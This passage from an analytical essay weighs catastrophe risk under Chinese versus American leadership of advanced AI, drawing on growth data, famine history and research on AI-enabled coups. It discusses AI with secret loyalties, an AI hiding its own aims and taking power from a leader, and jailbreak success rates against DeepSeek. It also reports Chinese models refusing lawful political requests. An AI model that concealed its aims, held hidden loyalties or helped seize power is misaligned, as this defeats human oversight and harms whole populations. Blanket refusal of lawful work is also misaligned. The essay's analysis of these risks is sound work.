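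Among autocracies, leaders' effect on growth was strong in countries without political parties and undetectable in countries with them. But a ruling party is not always enough to restrain a leader, because it cannot do much against one who can purge it. China had a ruling party throughout, yet it is one of Jones and Olken's own examples of a dramatic change, with average growth of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. *Leader Value Added* also points out that the result shows that leaders matter in general but provides little information about any particular leader.

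In *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, Knutsen (2018) measured the spread directly, using data on 184 countries from as early as 1789. He calculated each country's average growth per head in each decade.

| Annual growth over a decade | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Worst 5 per cent of decades | −2.7% or lower | −0.5% or lower |

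If output per head falls by 2.7 per cent a year, it is about a quarter lower after ten years. Autocracies also had most of the extremely good decades, so China's record of collapse under Mao and rapid growth after him is an extreme example of a general pattern. This pattern might have other causes, since autocracies have been more common in poor and unstable places. Knutsen compared each country only with itself at other times and still found steadier growth under democracy, but the result was not statistically significant in one of his two versions of the test.

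Knutsen found that autocracies with strong, well-organised parties grew faster, while those whose legislatures could question and constrain the leader did not, and may have grown slightly more slowly. This fits badly with the idea that formal checks make autocracies safer. It matches the Chinese experience fairly well, since the National People's Congress has never restrained a leader but the habits of senior party members sometimes did.

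*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) distinguishes personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, which have stronger institutions. In its data for 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. The paper names Xi as a leader who has been dismantling checks on his own power. If its result holds for China, his rule should reduce growth. But growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies, so a return to collective leadership might raise China's average growth without removing the danger of an extreme outcome.

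### Famine and free speech

The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He gives China as a leading example of what can happen without these protections, saying that the party's policies went uncorrected for three years because no opposition party, newspaper or election could challenge them. India, also very poor, had its last great famine in 1943 under British rule and has not had one on that scale since independence. Sen says preventing a famine is usually cheap, because the government can give the poorest people paid work so that they can buy food. A government that must answer to voters and reporters has a strong reason to do this.

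In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), famine researcher Alex de Waal checked this claim by plotting historical famines against a score for freedom of expression. Most famines, and especially the largest, struck where speech was restricted. The exceptions include Bihar in India in 1966 and 1967, southern Sudan in 1988, and famines in Malawi and Niger. Some of these were comparatively small, with fewer than 100,000 deaths, and Malawi's government arguably could do very little. In other cases the victims belonged to groups with little political influence.

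Sen's rule is thus a strong tendency with some exceptions. It explains the famine of 1959 better than it predicts future ones, because China has gone more than sixty years without a famine even though it still has no free press. Censorship removes a safeguard, but a famine also requires something to cut off people's food.

Sen himself, in work with the economist Jean Drèze, pointed out that India's freedoms did much less about ordinary hunger and disease. In the mid-1980s India had about 12 deaths per thousand people each year and China about 7. Applied to India's 781 million people, the difference was

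0.005 × 781 million ≈ 3.9 million deaths a year.

At that rate, India lost more people every eight years than China lost in the whole famine, even if the famine killed nearly 30 million. China's death registers were incomplete, and the demographer Judith Banister's corrected death rate of about 8 per thousand makes the period closer to ten years, but the comparison still holds. Starvation gets more news coverage than children's deaths from diarrhoea. Despite its crimes, Mao's government had brought basic medical care to the villages, and life expectancy rose from the low forties to the high sixties before the market reforms began.

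This is a serious objection to judging governments only by their worst years. A poor person choosing where to live in 1950, without knowing which decade would be dangerous, might reasonably have preferred China. But saving the lives China saved did not necessarily require dictatorship. The Indian state of Kerala achieved health comparable to China's with elections and a free press.

### The American record

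The argument's fifth premise is that a transition to advanced AI is more dangerous if the CCP leads it. A high tail risk under CCP rule supports this premise only if the alternative, usually the United States, has a lower one.

The worst catastrophe within the United States was slavery. By 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved, and ending slavery took a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The country already had competitive elections and a lively press, but enslaved people could not vote, and in the South they could not safely speak out. Abroad, the United States fought a war in Vietnam that killed one to three million Vietnamese. It supported Indonesia's army in 1965 and 1966 while soldiers and militias killed perhaps half a million suspected communists, and it organised the 1954 coup in Guatemala, where a civil war later killed about 200,000 people.

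If we count disasters by who helped to cause them instead of where they happened, the United States has at least one with a million deaths since 1949 (the Vietnam War), and China has two. That difference is much smaller than in the domestic record. The United States shared responsibility for Vietnam with others, and China also did harm abroad, most seriously as the main foreign backer of the Khmer Rouge. But even the highest estimate of deaths in Vietnam is less than a fifth of the lowest standard estimate for the Great Leap famine.

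These cases fit de Waal's exceptions. Democracy protects people who can punish the government, but it does much less for minorities, colonial subjects and foreigners. When about three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, Britain had a parliament and newspapers, but Bengalis could not vote its government out. The evidence that an American lead would be safer than a Chinese one is therefore fairly strong for Americans but weaker for the rest of the world, including the people of China, because they could not vote in American elections.

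The United States might also become less democratic. Venezuela had been a democracy for four decades when voters elected Hugo Chávez in 1998, and under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, it had one of the economic collapses that Knutsen lists among the worst under autocracy. Suppose an intact American democracy has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and that the chance would rise to Mao's 7.4 per cent under a leader nobody could stop. If the chance of such a leader were about 9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in China, the annual American risk would equal the illustrative Chinese figure of 0.7 per cent.

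On these assumptions, the comparison depends almost entirely on which country is more likely to have a leader nobody can stop. China is already much closer to that. An American president would still have to overcome independent courts, state governments and an opposition party that can win elections, while Xi faces no such obstacles and has removed most of the colleagues who might have resisted him.

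## Could AI remove the remaining checks on a leader?

Xi can dismiss almost anyone in China, but he cannot govern the country alone. He needs soldiers and police to obey him, officials to carry out his policies, and hundreds of millions of people to do the work that sustains the state. His colleagues could still unite against him, though that now looks unlikely, and he will eventually die. The argument's fourth premise is that AI could let a leader remove such checks.

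Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known version of the argument that AI could remove these checks in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He says an autocracy with powerful AI would not have such limits. Panickssery, who quotes the passage, reads it as a fear that nobody could ever overthrow the Chinese government.

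Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar had explained the mechanism in more detail nine months earlier in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these groups can refuse to help. Sufficiently advanced AI systems could replace them all and be "singularly loyal" to one person, meaning that they follow his orders over anyone else's. He could then replace even the supporters who had helped him to power.

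Davidson and his colleagues stress that this would require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. The AI would have to outperform the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and weapons development, and to control robots that could fully replace soldiers and manual workers. But some checks would weaken long before AI reached that level.

### Soldiers and officials

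A soldier can refuse an order, as Major General Xu Qinxian did in 1989. The operator of an ordinary drone can also refuse, and can fly only one drone at a time. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI removes both limits. The paper gives the example of Turkey's Kargu-2, a drone that can find and attack people without constant human guidance.

A single refusal to launch a nuclear weapon may save millions of lives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, talked his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The captain wrongly believed that war had begun. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI would leave any room for such disobedience.

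Ruling a country by force takes more than hitting targets, however. Machines would have to search buildings, arrest the right people and guard a city for months, and no country has robots that can do this in place of infantry or riot police. China's army is buying commercial AI, and Anthropic reports that the army uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. People still have to direct and repair such swarms, but a leader who needs fewer soldiers depends on fewer people being willing to obey. In 1989, the leadership only had to replace Xu as commander to use his army.

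Officials restrain a leader less openly, by delaying his orders, softening them or hiding what they have done. AI is likely to weaken this check sooner, because much of an official's work is reading, writing and comparing records. In January 2026 AI was already doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Similar systems could draft a ministry's instructions and check whether each county had followed them.

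Xinjiang shows how far this had gone in China several years ago. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents and flags people for investigation. It was already running when Wang Yongzhi quietly released thousands of people from the camps in Yarkand, but local officials still controlled releases. If the platform had also reported every release to the regional capital, Wang could hardly have kept his decision quiet for long. Such reporting would have required good record-keeping more than advanced AI.

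### Colleagues and workers

Senior leaders who want to restrain a dictator have to find out who would join them, and anyone they approach might report them. Suppose that a member of the Politburo has to sound out six colleagues, and that each conversation independently has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the leader. The chance that he hears of none of them is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53 per cent.

If automated monitoring of calls, messages and movements raises the risk to 30 per cent per conversation, that chance becomes

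0.7⁶ ≈ 12 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even imperfect monitoring can discourage a conspiracy. AI can already transcribe and search conversations cheaply, so weakening this check requires the least technical progress. Nobody outside China's security agencies knows whether they use such tools on the Politburo.

Colleagues also need time to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the twentieth century's technical progress happened ten times as fast and the Cuban missile crisis lasted 31 hours. People would still think and hold meetings at their usual speed. A leader with better AI might settle a matter before a committee that meets once a month could discuss it.

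A ruler needs a great deal of cooperation from the general population. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after dissatisfaction spread through much of society. It could not run the country without cooperation. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might let such a government replace the people who refused to cooperate.

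Hadshar made a similar point about labour when Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her in December 2025. People can sell their work, and a government can lock them up but cannot confiscate their ability to work. If AI did everything of economic value, people would lose that leverage. The state could fund itself from its AI industry, much as some autocracies fund themselves from oil and have little need of their citizens' taxes.

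China is a long way from that. Hadshar said that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power. AI has improved a great deal since then, but Chinese farms, factories and hospitals still need people. The transition could also be dangerous for the party, because *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that replacing workers makes the traditional ways of managing them less effective. A leader who automated most jobs before automating the police would need human officers to control a very large number of unemployed people.

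### The people who obeyed Mao

Amodei's claim that there is a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be doesn't fit the history of Mao's campaigns very well. Local officials kept taking grain from starving villages in the winter of 1959, and the revolutionary committees of 1968 found plenty of people willing to kill. If such a limit existed, it was too high to prevent either catastrophe.

Many officials did more than their orders required, because they were afraid or wanted promotion. An AI system has no career to advance and no family to protect, so it might have had less reason than a frightened county secretary to invent a record harvest and then collect grain to match. Replacing such officials with AI could therefore have saved lives, provided that the leader's own instructions were less extreme than what his subordinates did.

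Officials' reluctance gave people some protection in places such as Jiangxi, where leaders quietly avoided carrying out parts of the Great Leap Forward. AI systems that applied the same plan everywhere would have removed this protection.

During the Cultural Revolution, Mao needed students, soldiers and junior officials to help him break the party hierarchy. With an obedient automated state, he could have removed Liu Shaoqi without them. The result might have been a quiet purge with far fewer deaths, or a more thorough persecution that nobody could resist.

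Both campaigns ended because Mao still depended on people and was mortal. A ruler whose machines grew the food and guarded the capital would have felt much less pressure to retreat in 1960, and his allies would have been much harder to arrest after his death in 1976. The fourth premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about how disasters end than as one about whether people will agree to take part in them.

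AI might also change what a ruler needs ideology for. Davidson told Filan that leaders seizing more power have to offer plausible justifications that their supporters can rally behind, and that AI would reduce this need. Mao's doctrine helped him mobilise millions of people. A leader with AI systems that obeyed him could drop his doctrine if he had never believed in it. If he was sincere, he would no longer have to adjust it to what his followers would accept.

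### Would AI add much to Xi's power?

Xi removed his rivals without AI. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's elite, described how in a May 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Xi first persuaded Hu Jintao to join him against Zhou Yongkang, who controlled the police and was the most threatening figure at the time. He then formed a new coalition against each successive rival. Stalin had risen in much the same way. If a leader can remove rivals through ordinary politics, AI may not add much.

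That objection is a good one when applied to Xi's colleagues, because they have so little power left to lose. But after every purge, he has had to rely on new generals and ministers whom he might come to distrust. The purges also haven't reduced the state's need for workers or prolonged his life. AI could add most to his power by removing these limits, but doing so would also require the most advanced systems.

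Another objection is that a ruler who replaced his few hundred generals with software would still depend on the people who built and ran it, perhaps a few hundred engineers. Davidson and his colleagues think AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to introduce them. But the engineers would be easier to watch than an entire army, and the ruler might need fewer of them as AI took over more of the research.

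China would also need enough computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4 per cent of the total computing power of those Nvidia makes, and 2 per cent in 2027. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. This shortage is a serious obstacle to automating an economy, but probably a minor one to monitoring a few thousand senior officials.

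*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that strong states have relied on loyalty, sacrifice and honour to motivate people, and that a machine can only simulate these. A ruler might not care, since he needs obedience more than devotion. But he would have to be sure that the machine was really obedient, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check. Forethought warns that an AI system might help a leader seize power while hiding aims of its own, and then take power from him.

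### The party's fear of losing control

Shih thinks the party is well aware of such dangers. He told Patel that it fears somebody, abroad or inside the party, will use AI to usurp its power. His main evidence is a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member responsible for science and technology. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said China must not go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes are.

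Shih expects the party to place people in every government agency and company that uses AI, with the authority to stop it. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team with that authority. He also thinks the party would want a person to check whatever a model produced, however well its makers had trained it. If he is right, China may keep human enforcers longer than the technology requires.

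The evidence for this is mixed. Patel pointed out that after DeepSeek's success the authorities encouraged big companies to adopt its models as fast as they could, and that Xi met its founder. Shih replied that the party wants both the technology and the means to stop it. He bases his prediction largely on one speech and on the party's internet censorship, which is a reasonable guide because it has lasted for decades.

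Ding once ran Xi's personal office, and Shih says that Xi trusts him absolutely, for reasons no outsider has been able to explain. If someone like Ding controlled the brakes on AI, they would help stop a rogue system or an ambitious general, but not Xi. They would even strengthen Xi if they prevented everyone else from using AI for political ends. The party's caution is therefore more reassuring about the risk of losing control of AI than about the risk of one-man rule.

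Shih also suggests that Xi learned from the Cultural Revolution never to be on the losing side of a political struggle. If so, he would have a strong motive to make sure no one else could use AI against him.

### Machines that refuse

AI systems might provide some of the resistance that people provide now. Forethought recommends that developers train their systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that independent groups test whether the systems do so. It also recommends that governments buy systems for critical uses from several suppliers, so that no company or official controls them all.

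Chinese models have been weak at refusing harmful requests. In a test by a US government centre that Anthropic cites, a DeepSeek model from 2025 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Newer Chinese models may do better, but the test measured resistance to outsiders, and a government that owned a system could retrain it to comply.

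An even harder problem in China is that the leader can change the law. An AI system that obeyed the constitution perfectly would have had no reason to object when the legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2018. Mao also followed the party's procedures when he began purging its leadership in May 1966. Training AI to refuse unlawful orders would work much better in a country where independent courts decide what is lawful. Davidson and his colleagues designed their safeguards mainly for democracies.

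### The same danger in democracies

Democracies would need those safeguards, because AI could remove their checks too. Davidson told Filan that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law, which makes it very hard for a president to use them to seize power. But he thinks it might be entirely legal to program military robots to follow the president's instructions. Hadshar described a scenario to Qureshi in which a country keeps holding elections, but a small group that controls AI chooses the candidates and makes the important decisions.

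Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including the Xinjiang platform, American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Russian surveillance system. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between political systems, but they found several in both democracies and autocracies, such as police use of data collected for other purposes, and human oversight that failed because users ignored the rules. They chose cases with enough public information in English, so their results do not show how common these features are, or whether the harm was equally severe in both.

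Amodei accepts that the danger extends beyond autocracies. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He also describes AI companies, by implication including his own, as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

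The United States starts with more checks on its leader than China does, but it also has the most capable AI, so it may be able to replace soldiers and officials with AI first. AI therefore strengthens the case for worrying about a Chinese leader more than it strengthens the claim that an American lead in AI is safer.

### What "under human control" leaves out

The Chinese government's standard answer to fears about AI is that it must always be under human control. Xi said this at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, as the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI recalled a month later (Sun (2026), in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*). He repeated the phrase at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). When he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should work together to guard against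 AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Trump was less enthusiastic about rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Bessent announced a more specific agreement the next day. He said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions.

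Such a pledge is meant to prevent AI from acting without orders or against them. It does not limit a person who gives terrible orders to AI that obeys. Humans controlled the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution throughout. If an army of drones attacked only when Xi told it to, a human would be involved in every operation, and removing the officers between him and the drones would make his control more complete.

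A pledge would restrain the leader only if it required the consent of several people who were free to refuse. Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, a rule that would cover presidents and party leaders as well as generals. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua described anything like it.

The November agreement could still be useful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that preserving human authority, even in an adversary's armed forces, may be safer for everyone than letting AI act unchecked. If the two governments took "involved" to mean that officers at several levels must approve an attack, an officer like Arkhipov would have a chance to object.

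### After the leader's death

Death is the one check that no Chinese leader has escaped, and Mao's death made it possible to repudiate the Cultural Revolution. AI might postpone a leader's death, since very rapid research could lead to medical advances that drastically extend healthy life, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing caught Xi telling Vladimir Putin that some people expect humans to live to 150 this century. But Xi is 73, and no treatment available in 2026 would keep him alive for many decades.

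Davidson and his colleagues are more concerned that a ruler could use AI to preserve and pursue his goals far into the future. Mao's heirs tried to preserve his goals without AI. In February 1977 the party's main newspapers promised to uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given, a policy known as the "two whatevers". The policy suited Hua Guofeng, whose claim to lead rested on Mao having chosen him, but it lasted less than two years. Many officials wanted the party to overturn Mao's verdicts against them, and Deng's allies argued that practice was the only test of truth. The party kept Mao Zedong Thought but reinterpreted it.

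AI could enforce a dead leader's instructions more faithfully only if his successors could not retrain it or switch it off. It would need control over weapons, money, electricity and its own computers. It would also have to apply old instructions to situations he had never imagined, and pass them on unchanged to newer systems. No AI system in late 2026 comes close to meeting these conditions. People decide which models to run and replace them often, so a successor would have many opportunities to change the models' instructions.

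Even so, making bad rule last longer could do more harm than making it more likely to begin. Suppose that a leader nobody can stop takes over with a chance of *a* per year, and that his kind of rule ends with a chance of *b* per year. In the long run, the share of time a country spends under such leaders is

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

China's leaders since 1949 have averaged about 13 years in power, which corresponds to a *b* of about 7.7 per cent. The other figures below are only illustrative.

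| Case | Chance per year that it begins | Chance per year that it ends | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1% | 7.7% | 11% |
| AI makes takeover twice as likely | 2% | 7.7% | 21% |
| AI makes the regime last longer | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Complete lock-in | 1% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the chance of takeover hardly matters, because any chance above zero eventually leads to a regime that never ends. So people who think AI-enabled lock-in is improbable can still consider it the most important part of the argument.

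Much would depend on whether the systems obeyed a person or an office. If they obeyed whoever was general secretary, Xi's successor would inherit his power and could use it to reverse his policies, perhaps faster than Deng reversed Mao's. The successor could also do something worse, and rivals would have more reason to fight over the post. If the systems obeyed only Xi, then after his death either no one would command them or they would keep following his last instructions.

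Xi might prefer the second arrangement, because an heir could not turn the machines against him while he was alive. With less to fear from an heir, he might finally name one. Whether that heir could later change course would depend on rules set beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only before AI becomes so capable, and in China any such agreement would currently need Xi's consent.

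## Would AI prevent such errors or enlarge them?

Delaney expects AI to help a ruler whom nobody can remove make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the harm he does. Market prices reflect what millions of buyers and sellers know, while a central planner has to rely on reports. Delaney thinks superintelligence could for the first time make central planning competitive with the market. Such an economy might not be fully efficient, but it would probably avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward.

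In the discussion under his post, he was less certain and wondered whether a far more complicated economy might still need markets. Wei Dai replied that many AI agents would process information separately, but that each would be a copy of one central system or share its values, because this wastes the least. Such an economy would lack the unauthorized experiments that helped China recover from Mao. Household farming spread after villagers in Anhui divided collective land without permission and grew more food. If the same obedient system managed every farm, nobody would break the rules and discover something better, so the system would have to propose such experiments itself.

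### Ignorance, lies and bad aims

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper on dictators' blunders, describes disasters such as the Leap as miscalculations by a leader in a system where better-informed subordinates cannot stop him. In its model, repression protects a dictator for now but means he would lose more if he fell. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes further bad decisions more likely.

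To judge what AI could change, it helps to separate three failures:

1. The ruler does not know what is happening.
2. His subordinates have reason to lie to him.
3. He wants the wrong thing, or will not stop when he learns what it costs.

AI could help most with errors caused by ignorance. Satellites can photograph every field, and software can estimate harvests from the pictures without relying on reports from county secretaries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that AI already forecasts some geopolitical events about as well as the best humans. It recommends tuning such systems for accuracy even when the answer is unpopular.

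Direct measurement would also make officials' lies less useful. But the people who build the system and present its results may be as frightened as the county secretary was. An obedient AI could warn the ruler that his plan will kill people, but it would carry out the plan if he insisted.

### Accurate grain figures in 1959

If Mao had known the true harvest of every county in October 1959, as the state began collecting grain, he would have seen how far the national harvest had fallen and which counties could not meet their quotas. The figures would also have disproved the common excuse that villagers were hiding large amounts of grain, a claim made in a Guangdong report that Mao had passed on to the provinces in February 1959.

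Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the excess deaths to rigid quotas. With a death toll of 16.5 to 30 million, roughly 5 to 13 million lives could have been saved at most. The real limit is lower, because some of those people had died before October 1959.

Reaching even that lower limit would have required Mao to cut procurement once he saw the figures, and his conduct around Lushan makes it doubtful that he would have. He had known of the danger that spring and still revived the harmful policies after Peng Dehuai's letter. Colleagues who blamed poor harvests on lax local officials might have used a map of the counties with the worst shortfalls to decide which officials to suspect. But Mao would have found it harder to dismiss satellite measurements as a rival's attack than to dismiss Peng's letter that way.

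If the chance that Mao would have acted on accurate figures was between one in four and one in two, the expected saving is roughly 1 to 6 million lives. Those odds are guesses, but on any reasonable guess, accurate figures would have been enormously valuable and most of the famine's victims would still have died.

A weekly count of deaths might have moved Mao more than a count of grain. He ordered investigations in October 1960, when he learned how many people had died in Xinyang, and a weekly count would have given him that news the previous winter.

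Delaney's claim looks stronger if we imagine AI managing the farms from 1958. A competent system would have advised against dense planting and against taking peasants from the harvest to make iron. Kasahara and Li estimate that keeping the 1959 harvest at its 1957 level would have cut the next year's excess deaths by 45 per cent. But Mao would have had to take the advice, and he had just pushed aside his human planners for being too cautious. Xi, too, kept zero-COVID in place for months after researchers in Shanghai had published a safer way to end it.

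### Perfect knowledge of dissent in 1966

If Mao had known in 1966 exactly who disagreed with him, fewer people might have suffered at first. He would have seen that nearly all of the accused were loyal, so he would have had no need to hunt for "anti-party cliques" that year or for hidden enemies in 1968.

This knowledge would have done little to protect the families killed over their old class labels, because proof that a landlord's grandson admired Mao would not have removed his label.

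It would also have exposed the people who later ended the Cultural Revolution. Deng Xiaoping returned to office in 1973 after promising Mao never to overturn its verdicts. Three years after Mao's death, he was overturning them. A leader who could read Deng's mind would have left him in internal exile, and might have removed Marshal Ye Jianying long before Ye could help arrest the Gang of Four. The result could have been a less bloody Cultural Revolution that lasted much longer.

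No real system would be perfect, and even a small error rate matters when few people are guilty. Say that 5 per cent of China's 2.4 million party and government functionaries in 1965 secretly opposed Mao, which is 120,000 people. A system that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly accused 5 per cent of the others would produce

0.90 × 120,000 = 108,000 correct accusations

and

0.05 × 2,280,000 = 114,000 false ones.

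More than half of the accused would be loyal. If the leader thought the system infallible, they would have no way to convince him.

### Does AI improve what a ruler knows?

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI may leave dictators worse informed. AI seems to let a ruler learn what his subjects think without elections or open debate, but it gives biased answers when trained on biased data. People harmed by the bias can reveal it by protesting in a democracy, but in an autocracy they usually keep quiet, and the ruler may see a consensus that does not exist.

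The political scientist Eddie Yang has since tested part of this argument. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), he scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. Because people censor themselves or pretend to agree with the government, their posts can cripple an AI system trained on them. The more a government represses people, the less its AI can learn from what they write. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang adds that better algorithms, more data and more computing power are not enough to solve this problem.

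Propaganda also distorts the data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. When they trained a model on additional documents, material scripted by the Chinese state changed its political answers more than other Chinese media did, and much more than general Chinese text from the internet, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. A leader who asks such a model how his policy is going may get an answer shaped by his own state media.

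These findings apply to opinions, which people can hide, and not to the size of a wheat crop. AI could therefore probably give a ruler good harvest figures but a much less accurate list of the people who disagree with him. The 1959 experiment is closer to what technology can do than the 1966 one. Yang's result also covers only what people write. A government that can track their purchases, journeys and contacts has evidence that is harder to fake.

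*The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) models how flattery cuts a dictator off from the truth, and notes that a more sophisticated dictator would look for sources outside his inner circle. AI could be such a source, but only if its makers let it contradict him.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

Chinese developers have strong reasons not to let AI contradict party ideology. Rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service that could influence public opinion.

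Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek refusing about 36 per cent of the time. None of the other models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist.

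The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weak technology cannot explain all of it. But seven of the nine models were from 2023, and the comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newer models and a cleverer test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the names of the cities and the government. Some requests asked for help organising people, and others only expressed an opinion. The four main Chinese models responded as follows in English.

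| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Set in China | 86% |
| Set in a foreign country | 24% |
| Set in an invented place | 28% |
| Organising people, all settings | 60% |
| Expressing an opinion, all settings | 33% |

Chinese models even refused 54 per cent of requests to organise support for the government. American models also refused more often when the setting was China, though at much lower rates. A separate comparison found no statistically significant difference between the two countries' models in how much they single out political requests.

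The Chinese models refused 42 per cent of requests involving criticism of the government with no attempt to organise anyone. Yet when the researchers asked them only to classify such criticism, three of the four recognised 95 per cent of the time that it made no such attempt. China's censors have traditionally tolerated some complaints because leaders learn from them about corrupt officials and failing policies. Liu and colleagues argue that models which block complaints along with protest plans leave the ruler with less information.

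Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when it steers them elsewhere. In Chinese, 23 per cent of the models' political answers steered the user away without openly refusing, often to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examines a similar shift in models that interpret images.

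Most questions do not trigger these restrictions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested DeepSeek on a broad range of social topics from July to September 2025 and recorded refusal rates of only 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. But the topics DeepSeek refused most often in Chinese included the persecution of intellectuals and "suffering under communist rule". An official who relied on it could therefore get help with most subjects, but would be more likely to be refused when asking about abuses by earlier officials.

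An AI model's advice could also make a cover-up seem reasonable. *DeepSeek for healthcare* describes a test about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, in which the model supported suppressing protesting parents and restricting journalists. A county secretary in 1959 could reach that kind of conclusion without AI, but a secretary with doubts would not have found support for them in this model's advice.

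These researchers all tested publicly available products, but Xi could order a version without the restrictions. Developers already adapt their models to their audience. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures and found that Chinese models aimed at domestic users differed from those aimed at users abroad. An uncensored model for the leadership is therefore quite feasible. Its engineers would still have to decide how it should answer if Xi asked whether his own policy had failed, and they would know that Mao purged Peng Dehuai for criticizing the Great Leap Forward.

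### Is China's AI drive another Great Leap?

Some American analysts think China could repeat the mistakes of the Great Leap Forward as it develops AI. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers find "unnerving resonances" between the government's sprint to lead the world in AI by 2030 and earlier state campaigns that ended in tragedy, including the Leap and China's commercial satellite launches. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this passage. Drexel and Withers consider China an unusually likely origin of an AI catastrophe because the party acts hastily, has a poor record in crises and censors information about accidents. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) made a similar case, citing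 Chernobyl as a warning.

China's national AI plan mobilised ministries, research institutes and local governments (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), as Mao's steel campaign did. Local officials who want promotion can again announce impressive projects. The Daily Economy's *China's AI Hype Echoes Mao's 'Satellite' Era*, an opinion piece, compares today's boasts about Chinese AI with the false harvest records of 1958. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them, while Mao's planners could not easily check a county's harvest.

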